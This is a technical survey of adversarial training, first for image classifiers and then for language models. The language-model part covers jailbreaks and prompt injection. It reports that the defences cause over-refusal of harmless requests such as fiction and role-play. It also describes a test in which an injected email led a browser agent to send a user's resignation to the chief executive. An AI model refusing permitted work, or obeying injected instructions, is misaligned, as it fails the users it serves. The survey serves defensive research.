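Experiments on real images compared two training losses. Both need one adversarial copy of the image for each type of attack. The average loss gives every copy equal weight, while the worst-case loss counts only the copy with the highest loss. If two copies have losses of 0.4 and 1.6, the average loss is 1.0 and the worst-case loss is 1.6. Training on the worst-case loss updates the model using only the second copy.

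The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8.

| Training | Attacker picks the worse attack for each image | Average over both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| L1 only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, average loss | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, worst-case loss | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 68.6% |

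The worst-case loss was 1.7 points ahead when the attacker could choose between the two attacks, which is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 test images. Both losses did better than training on either attack alone, but they fell 5 to 7 points short of a hypothetical network that matches, on each attack, the network trained only on that attack. Computation also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

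MNIST proved harder, although people often treat it as solved. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their network, trained against L-infinity attacks, also resisted L2 changes as large as 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same kind of network and tested it with a set of attacks including some that don't use gradients. They measured 11.3% accuracy at an L2 size of only 2.

The first layer of the network had learnt to ignore pixel values below about ε. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity attacker limited to 0.3 can't raise them past this threshold. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can, for example by raising 25 pixels by 0.4 each. But the gradient for a black pixel is zero until it crosses the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The threshold probably also explains the sharp drop in accuracy just above ε = 0.3.

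Networks trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together learnt the same thresholds, and their accuracy was only about 50% when the attacker could choose among the three. Thresholding gave a lower training loss on L1 and L2 attacks than training on those attacks directly, although direct training seemed to produce real robustness. So PGD training can also reward gradient masking when it covers several norms.

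Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks for different norms into one. At each step, their inner attack computes a move in every norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. They suggest that the accuracies Tramèr and Boneh reported could be too high because the attacks had no random restarts, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

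An attacker can also combine several kinds of change in one image. Against a linear classifier, combining changes bounded by different norms doesn't make the attack stronger. Using half of each budget produces half of each shift in the score, so the total can't exceed the larger full shift. This limit doesn't hold for rotations. One CIFAR-10 network had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could either rotate the image or change its pixels, but 56.0% when the attacker could do some of both. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

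Colour changes conflict with pixel noise even more. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained networks on seven attacks at once, two of them norm-bounded and five based on colour or brightness. The table shows results for a residual network on CIFAR-100. ACE is one of the colour attacks, and RAMP and MNG are earlier defences against several attacks.

| Method | L-infinity | ACE | Average of all seven |
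|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Average loss | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

Xie and colleagues trace the conflict to the input gradient. To tell two classes apart, a network must change its output as the image moves in some direction u. If u is partly a colour change, a network that ignores colour can use only the rest of u. Suppose u has length 1 and the part that no colour change can produce has length 0.6. The gradient must then be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as long to keep the same difference in output between the classes. For small L2 budgets, the damage from pixel noise is proportional to the gradient's length, so it also rises by two thirds.

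Their remedy, TaFD, uses a small classifier to predict the type of attack from the image's frequency content, then sends the image through one of six specialised branches. It had the best average in five of their six main comparisons. But the TaFD network in the table has at most 13.6% accuracy against an attacker who can choose the type of attack. Xie and colleagues also attacked the classifier directly. They fooled it without lowering the network's robust accuracy, but they acknowledge that pursuing two goals at once weakened the attack, so a better adaptive attack might succeed.

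### How many examples robustness requires

Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they made errors only on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had given a reason to expect this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), which showed that a dataset can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but still far too small to train a robust one.

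Their main example has two classes of images with d pixels. Each class has an average image, one the negative of the other, and each image is its class average plus Gaussian noise. Suppose d is 10,000, each pixel of the average image is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The learner takes a single training image, multiplies it by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result as the pixel weights of a linear classifier.

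On a new image, the score favours the correct class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,650. The classifier, trained on one example, is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift this score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.85, so the shift is about 24,000 and robust accuracy is practically zero. If the learner averages 25 training images instead of one, the noise in the weights falls to a fifth, the shift drops to about 6,400, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%.

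With n training images and noise σ, the attacker's shift per pixel is about 0.8εσ/√n as long as noise dominates the weights. It has to stay below 1, the strength of the signal, so n has to exceed (0.8εσ)². The noise can grow until σ² is roughly proportional to √d before one example is no longer enough for clean accuracy. At that level of noise,

examples needed for robustness ≈ constant × ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, any method has an expected robust error close to 50%. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55, and for a typical ImageNet input it is 388. These values don't predict how many photographs a model would need, because real images don't follow the Gaussian model and the constants are unknown.

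Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model that approximates MNIST's nearly black-and-white images by making every pixel exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two values doesn't need the extra examples, because rounding removes the attack. Rounding is similar to the thresholding that Mądry's kind of network learnt, and it helps only while the attacker can't push a pixel past the threshold.

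Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The network classified almost all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points.

### Robust overfitting

The gap widens if training goes on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8%, shortly after they first reduced the learning rate at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the adversarial loss on the training images kept decreasing.

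They call this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it doesn't depend on a one-step attack, and the decline is gradual. It appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

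The simplest remedy is to use the version of the network saved at its best point in training. Rice and colleagues showed that 1,000 held-out images are enough to find that point. A small residual network chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they chose it using the test set.

Early stopping also changes the comparison between TRADES and PGD training. TRADES had scored 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's network. Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early and reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES tests. TRADES fell to 49.4% when they ran it to the end. Most of its reported 9.6-point advantage therefore seems to come from when training stopped.

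Standard treatments for overfitting did no better than early stopping. At the end of training, the small network scored 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. A penalty on large weights gave 44.8%. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline either, and they lowered the peak.

Extra data did help when Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier. The best checkpoint during training reached 59.8% robust accuracy, about 6.5 points more than early stopping alone. But accuracy varied so much between epochs that it averaged only 52.9% at the end of training, so this method also needs early stopping.

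Image generators can supply extra training data without further collection. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes work that trained on images generated by diffusion models, and later work that gained more robustness from better diffusion models. This fits the sample-complexity argument if the generated images add variety that the original dataset lacks.

But more images don't always help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute robust overfitting to the model memorising hard examples. They followed the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images in CIFAR-10. After the learning rate cut, robust accuracy on the hardest images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall, while accuracy on the easiest images hardly changed.

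With logistic loss, attacks affect hard images most. Suppose a hard image has a margin of 1 and an easy one a margin of 5. Their losses have slopes of size 0.27 and 0.007. An attack that lowers both margins by 1 raises these to 0.50 and 0.018, so the hard image's influence on training grows by much more than the easy one's.

Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images improved robustness, but the best number to remove is difficult to find. They therefore keep all the images and soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, to make the network less likely to memorise unusual images. Their finding is compatible with Schmidt's result, which assumes that every example comes from the same simple distribution and has a correct label.

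### Larger networks

A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, because it must give the right answer for every permitted change to an image as well as for the image itself. For example, a straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the squares that represent the permitted changes around them.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in each layer of Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number. Clean accuracy rose with size, so they measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. For networks with adversarial training, this ratio rose steadily as the networks grew and approached 1 against one-step attacks. It generally rose against iterative attacks too, but stayed far below 1 at every size. At the usual size and ε = 16, the ratio was about 0.95 for a one-step attack and 0.02 for the iterative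 attack toward the least likely class.

Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. The adversarial loss fell as the network grew. Under PGD training, the smallest networks gave every image the same answer, because a constant answer can have a lower adversarial loss than an accurate classifier. A network that assigns a probability of 10% to each digit has a loss of 2.30, which no attack can raise. Suppose the only accurate classifier a small network can represent has a clean loss of 0.1 and an adversarial loss of 6. When training uses only adversarial examples, the constant answer is better because 2.30 is lower than 6.

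A mixed loss can prevent this collapse without making the network robust. In the example, the accurate classifier has a mixed loss of 0.1 + 5.9w, which is below the constant answer's 2.30 whenever w is less than 37%. Minimizing the loss would therefore produce the accurate but fragile network at w = 23% and the constant answer at w = 50%. Lowering w can keep the network accurate, but it does not provide the robustness that would require a larger network.

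Increasing model size doesn't eliminate robust overfitting either. Rice and colleagues trained residual networks of many widths and found that wider ones generally had higher robust accuracy, both at their best point in training and at the end. But accuracy still fell between those two points at every width. The gains from a larger network can also be small. In Hou and Liu's experiments at 8/255, going from the small residual network to the wide one raised robust accuracy only from 43.1% to 45.1%.

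### How far scaling can go

Larger networks, more data and better training have together raised robust accuracy considerably. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, including one from 2020 with 60.0% robust accuracy and one from 2023 with 71.1%. An ordinary network in the same study had 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

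The large RobustBench network is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on clean images, at 93.7%, but its accuracy falls to 73.7% under attack. Most of the remaining problem is this 20-point gap. Robustness is harder to achieve on ImageNet. Even with perturbations limited to half the size used for CIFAR-10, the 2019 networks that Rice and colleagues examined reached at most 37.3% robust accuracy, and Qin's network from the same year reached 47%.

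Researchers estimate how much more computation could improve robustness by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of networks of different sizes and then extended to larger ones. Suppose successive tenfold increases in computation lower the robust error from 50% to 40%, then to 34% and 30.4%. Each gain is 60% of the one before, so further gains can't bring the error below 25%. This limit applies only if the pattern continues and the training method and data quality stay the same.

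In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) combined this approach with an evaluation by people. The human comparison is useful because a perturbation can change what an image shows. The benchmark still uses the original label, so a sensible answer to the altered image counts as a mistake. If permitted changes could turn 5% of the test images into pictures of another class, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most 95%.

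Large perturbation budgets can allow an attacker to change an image's true label. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could achieve that score. They also note that L2 changes of size 4.5 on MNIST are large enough to confuse people. RobustBench's budgets are much smaller and are meant to preserve the true label, but they may not do so for every image.

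### The exponential-misalignment argument

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks remain vulnerable because they classify far too many images as examples of each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that threshold.

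They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4 because most of the variance is along one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Another method of estimating dimension gave about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Its samples varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, even when the text was a string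 of meaningless letters.

A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. For a simple ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the squared distance from a random image includes the term (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this term is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. If the "cat" set passes that close to every picture of a dog, a small change to any of those pictures is enough to move it into the set.

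The theory predicts that more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust ones had a participation ratio of about 250, still 25 times that of photographs. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but in the 2023 network with 71.1% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest dimension were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer.

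Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness can't be achieved without reducing this dimension to roughly the human level. The correlation is striking but doesn't establish the cause. The argument that high dimension produces vulnerability relies on the ellipsoid model, and real sets may have very different shapes. Networks can also be considerably robust while the dimension remains very high. One from 2020 had 43.2% robust accuracy with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class.

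The sampling method may also account for part of the result. Every sample starts as noise that varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and the search stops as soon as the network is 90% confident. If a tiny change is enough, the finished samples are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension is close to 3,072. Samples for a robust network have to move further from the noise, so their lower dimension could be a consequence of robustness instead of its cause.

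The fixed threshold also makes the networks harder to compare. Robust networks typically give the correct class of a test image a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it at least 95%. A 90% threshold therefore excludes many normal photographs from a robust network's set but includes most of them in an ordinary network's.

The estimate of about 20 dimensions for humans has a similar weakness, because it describes the photographs in a dataset rather than all the images people would recognise. People still see a cat after small changes to any of the 3,072 pixel values, so the full set of images they accept extends at least slightly in every direction. A more direct test would be to train networks specifically to lower the dimension and see whether they became more robust. None of the 18 networks in the study had been trained this way.

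## The same recipe in language models

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. An attacker usually wants a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. The training loop is the same as for images, but the correct response to an attacked prompt is a refusal, and the clean part of the loss uses entirely different inputs from the adversarial part.

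### One loss, two datasets

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced R2D2, an early method of this kind. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss on reply y to prompt x, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply. Later methods use this objective, and R2D2's differs only slightly in the second term:

J̃ = a · J(θ, x + δ, s) − b · J(θ, x + δ, h) + c · J(θ, u, r)

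Here x is a harmful request, δ is the attacker's change to it, s is a safe reply and h is a harmful one. The inner attack optimizes δ to make h as likely as possible. The first term, the toward loss, makes s more likely, and the second, the away loss, makes h less likely. The third, the utility loss, preserves ordinary helpfulness by training on a harmless request u and a good answer r.

For images, training on adversarial examples alone (w = 100%) still teaches a network to tell classes apart, because each attacked image keeps its own label. In the language-model version, the correct response to every attacked prompt is a refusal, so without the utility loss a model can do well by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues added the utility loss to prevent this.

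Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set a = b = 0.5 and c = 1, and use seven harmless examples for every harmful one. The combined weight of both adversarial terms, w, is 50% if the losses are averaged separately over each dataset, as in their formula. If the code instead sums all the losses in a batch, w is 12.5%.

The away loss has no lower limit, since h can always become less likely. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost flatten the toward and away losses once they fall below a set value. (Their printed formula flattens them above it, which looks like a mistake.)

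Their main method is continuous adversarial training (CAT). A second one, CAPO, drops the utility data and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

m = log[p(s | x + δ) / p₀(s | x)] − log[p(h | x + δ) / p₀(h | x)]

loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a constant unrelated to the agreement weight in TRADES. With β = 0.25 the target is m = 2. Training then aims for a model that, under attack, favours the refusal over the harmful reply e² ≈ 7.4 times as strongly as the original did without an attack. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

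### Text, embeddings and activations

An image attack can nudge a pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient. A token either changes or stays the same, so a text attack has to run the model on many candidate texts instead. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example in R2D2 and 20 in CAT. Over a whole training run, the totals are 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. CAPO therefore needs 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, which is the figure they quote, and CAT needs about 700 times fewer.

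R2D2 resisted the text-search attack used in its training but became much less useful. It answered only 42.5% of 40 simple harmless requests written in the same imperative style as the harmful training prompts. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please", so it had partly learnt to recognise a style of sentence. Earlier tests did not reveal this because they used the chat format to measure safety but not knowledge.

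CAT instead attacks the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. An attack can change these numbers as smoothly as pixel values. CAT takes ten PGD steps and limits the L2 size of the change to each token's embedding. The changed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, so the model is protected against text attacks only if its robustness to embedding attacks generalises to them.

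The 2024 results varied by attack. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, CAT reduced the success rate of a text-search attack from 87.5% to 17.5%, but an attack that rewrites the whole prompt still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. The perturbations were essential, since training Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but no attack lowered the text search's success rate by only 2.5 points, while training with a single-step inner attack lowered it by 62.5 points. Xhonneux and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the embedding changes. The attack then succeeded on every model, as expected without gradient masking.

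A model's loss under embedding attacks had a reported correlation of 0.99 with its loss under the text search. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation came from about four models, so it is weak support for using one attack as a stand-in for the other.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why embedding attacks help at all. They analyse a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. After training with embedding changes of size up to ε, its error under attacks on the original inputs has an upper bound proportional to

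(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. M of the N examples in the prompt are under attack, each by up to ρ, and the σs measure how strongly the embedding step stretches its input in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound if the σs stay the same. But training with a different ε can change the σs too, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls.

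Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that takes 16 gradient steps and perturbs the embeddings and three later layers. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such attacks usually push the model toward a single kind of harmful reply. Their inner attack finds several perturbations at once and scores them higher when their effects differ. Two effects of length 1 score 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

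Chen and colleagues replace the utility loss with a penalty on the divergence between the original model's predictions on harmless prompts and the trained model's predictions on the same prompts under perturbation. This penalty is close to the agreement penalty in TRADES, except that the target comes from a frozen model.

### MixAT, from loop to results

Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine text and embedding attacks. They rephrase the harmful request as real text first, then perturb the embeddings of the rephrased version. Training goes as follows:

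1. Freeze an open chat model and add small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its layers.
2. Draw a batch of 64 examples, some harmful requests and some ordinary conversations.
3. With probability 50%, replace the batch's harmful requests with rephrased versions.
4. Take ten gradient steps in the embeddings, within an L2 budget of 0.075, to make the harmful reply more likely.
5. Compute the toward, away and utility losses, with CAT's weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and update the adapters.
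6. Return to step 2, for 300 updates in all.

On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this took four hours on two graphics processors and cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B. The first column is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven kinds of prompt, including the plain request, succeeded. XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests that look harmful. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench grades open-ended answers.

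| Training | Any attack succeeded | Refused, 40 simple requests | Refused, XSTest | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1% | 56.2% | 61.4% |
| R2D2, searched text | 77.5% | 70% | 66% | 56.1% | 50.2% |
| CAT, embeddings | 70% | 2.5% | 49% | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Rephrased text only | 77.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| MixAT | 15% | 2.5% | 26% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| MixAT with some searched text | 7.5% | 7.5% | 44% | 55.9% | 54.6% |

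Neither rephrasing nor embedding attacks lowered the success rate much alone, but stacking them cut it to 15%. Using one or the other in each batch gave 22.5%. The refusals and lower MT-Bench scores show that the added robustness made the models less useful. MMLU scores alone would not reveal this, because they hardly differ between the rows.

Over-refusal is worse on some other models. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7.5%, but the model then refused 53% of the XSTest requests, up from 1%. Llama-3-8B refused 60%.

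Dékány and colleagues also varied the share of batches with rephrased requests. Without any such batches, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of the harmful requests. A share of 10% brought this down to 22.5%, and larger shares gave figures between 5% and 20% with no clear trend. Kurakin's sweep on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Updating the attacks as the model changed also helped. When all the adversarial examples came from the original model, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to more than 50%.

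These figures are rough, since each harmful request counts for 2.5 percentage points. Three evaluations of the same CAT model, with new attacks each time, gave 70%, 40% and 55%. MixAT's results under attack varied less, but three MixAT models whose training differed only in the random seed refused 12%, 26% and 37% of the XSTest requests. The 18-point difference between the last two rows of the table could therefore be partly due to chance.

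Multiplying the adapters by a constant also adjusts the trade-off after training, which takes less compute than retraining with a different utility weight. Constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of usefulness, while constants above 1 led to many more refusals.

### What the utility weight buys

Fu and Wang compared CAT at its usual adversarial weight of 0.5 with a variant, ER-CAT, at 0.1. If the toward and away losses are counted separately, as before, w falls from 50% to 17%. ER-CAT also adds a penalty that keeps the σs of the embedding matrix close together. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of a text-search attack, followed by the share of ordinary answers that a judge model preferred to those of a fixed reference model, adjusted for length.

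| Model | Original | CAT, weight 0.5 | ER-CAT, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% / 76.9% | 12.6% / 36.7% | 16.4% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% / 91.0% | 7.4% / 15.8% | 7.6% / 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% / 86.0% | 3.4% / 45.7% | 2.4% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% / 91.1% | 20.6% / 77.1% | 16.8% / 74.1% |

Fu and Wang credit the penalty with the better trade-off on Vicuna and Mistral. But the comparison also cuts the adversarial weight fivefold, which could preserve usefulness on its own. Running CAT with an adversarial weight of 0.1 would separate the two effects. Neither explanation fits Llama-3.1, whose answers got worse at the lower weight.

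The drop in answer quality is much larger than the 2024 results suggested. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a drop from 6.7 to 5.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench for an earlier version of Mistral-7B, whereas here the preference rate falls from 91% to 16%. The training settings also differ, but comparing whole answers seems to reveal damage that coarser grading misses.

Another 2026 method redistributes weight among the adversarial examples without changing the utility weight. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) weights each adversarial example in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is the example's loss and a smaller τ favours hard examples more strongly. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 73% of the adversarial weight at τ = 2 and 55% at τ = 10.

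Adding this to CAPO on Mistral-7B reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version built on CAT reduced the rate to zero, but it answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. A model can always resist more attacks by refusing more requests. A second version answered about as many harmless requests as ordinary CAT and lowered the attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%.

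*CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against a learned attacker, found that refusals of harmless requests concentrate on fiction, games and role-play, which attackers often use. The paper presents these refusals as a tradeoff for robustness, but for a novelist they are errors. More harmless fiction in the utility data might reduce them, since the utility loss can only protect the kinds of request that appear in that data.

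*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains the model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain one. Like TRADES, the method relies on the model responding correctly to the unaltered input, so it can't help with harmful requests that the model already answers in plain form.

### Rounds of attack and retraining

In prompt injection, the user's request is harmless, but the model reads a web page, email or document in which someone has hidden hostile instructions. The model should ignore them and finish the user's task. This makes prompt injection closer to image classification than jailbreaking is, because the right answer is the same with and without the attack. A model that refused everything would fail both the clean and adversarial parts of the loss.

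According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies and researchers now commonly search for injections automatically and use whatever they find for adversarial training. Google DeepMind described its own work in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the clearest description of repeated rounds of search and training, applied to an agent that reads web pages and acts in the user's browser.

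OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker can test an attack on a simulated copy of the agent and see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't. When it finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains an updated agent on them, giving priority to those the current agent fails to resist, and releases the new version. OpenAI also uses the records of each attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. In one test before such an update, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a hostile email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

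This is the ordinary training loop over a much longer period, with a new attacker for each round instead of a new perturbation for each batch. MixAT was less robust when it used only old attacks, which suggests that the repetition is worthwhile. But OpenAI gives no success rates before and after retraining, no loss weights and no measure of how retraining affected ordinary tasks, so its account is better evidence that the loop exists than that it works. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

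Methods published in 2026 follow similar schemes. *CoDeL* alternates between attacker and defender, and each round's training set contains both attacked and clean contexts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* first trains an attacker against a frozen model, then trains the defender.

*SecPO* (2026) combines adversarial training with a loss that moves the model's response to contaminated text toward the one an ideal model is predicted to give. The highest success rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on templated or hand-designed injections. An attacker who studies SecPO may still find a stronger attack. In more general tests, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

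### Robustness without an agreed budget

Image researchers can all test at a budget of 8/255, even if they disagree about whether it is the right one, but text has no equivalent budget. Adding "not" can reverse a request, and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the correct response should change. An attacker who writes to a chatbot also has no reason to stay close to any original prompt.

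The budgets used in training don't fill this gap. MixAT allows an L2 change of 0.075 per token embedding, and the latent training in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* allows 6.0 in the activations. These budgets limit different quantities in different models, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

Limiting changes to each token's embedding to a distance of ε also excludes most real attacks. Suppose ε is 5% of the length of a typical embedding, and two tokens have embeddings of that length at right angles to each other. Replacing one token with the other moves the embedding by 1.41 times its length, or about 28 times ε. The limit also excludes adding tokens to the prompt. Even a perfect solution to the inner problem would therefore guarantee nothing about such prompts.

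A claim about a language model's robustness has to rest on a list of attacks instead, and the result depends on how the evaluator combines them. No single attack on the CAT version of Zephyr-7B succeeded more than 42.5% of the time, but at least one attack succeeded on 70% of the harmful requests. The result also depends on the number of attempts, and SecPO's evaluation allowed up to 800 per task. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Dékány and colleagues found that sampling several replies to the same prompt raised the chance of getting at least one harmful reply.
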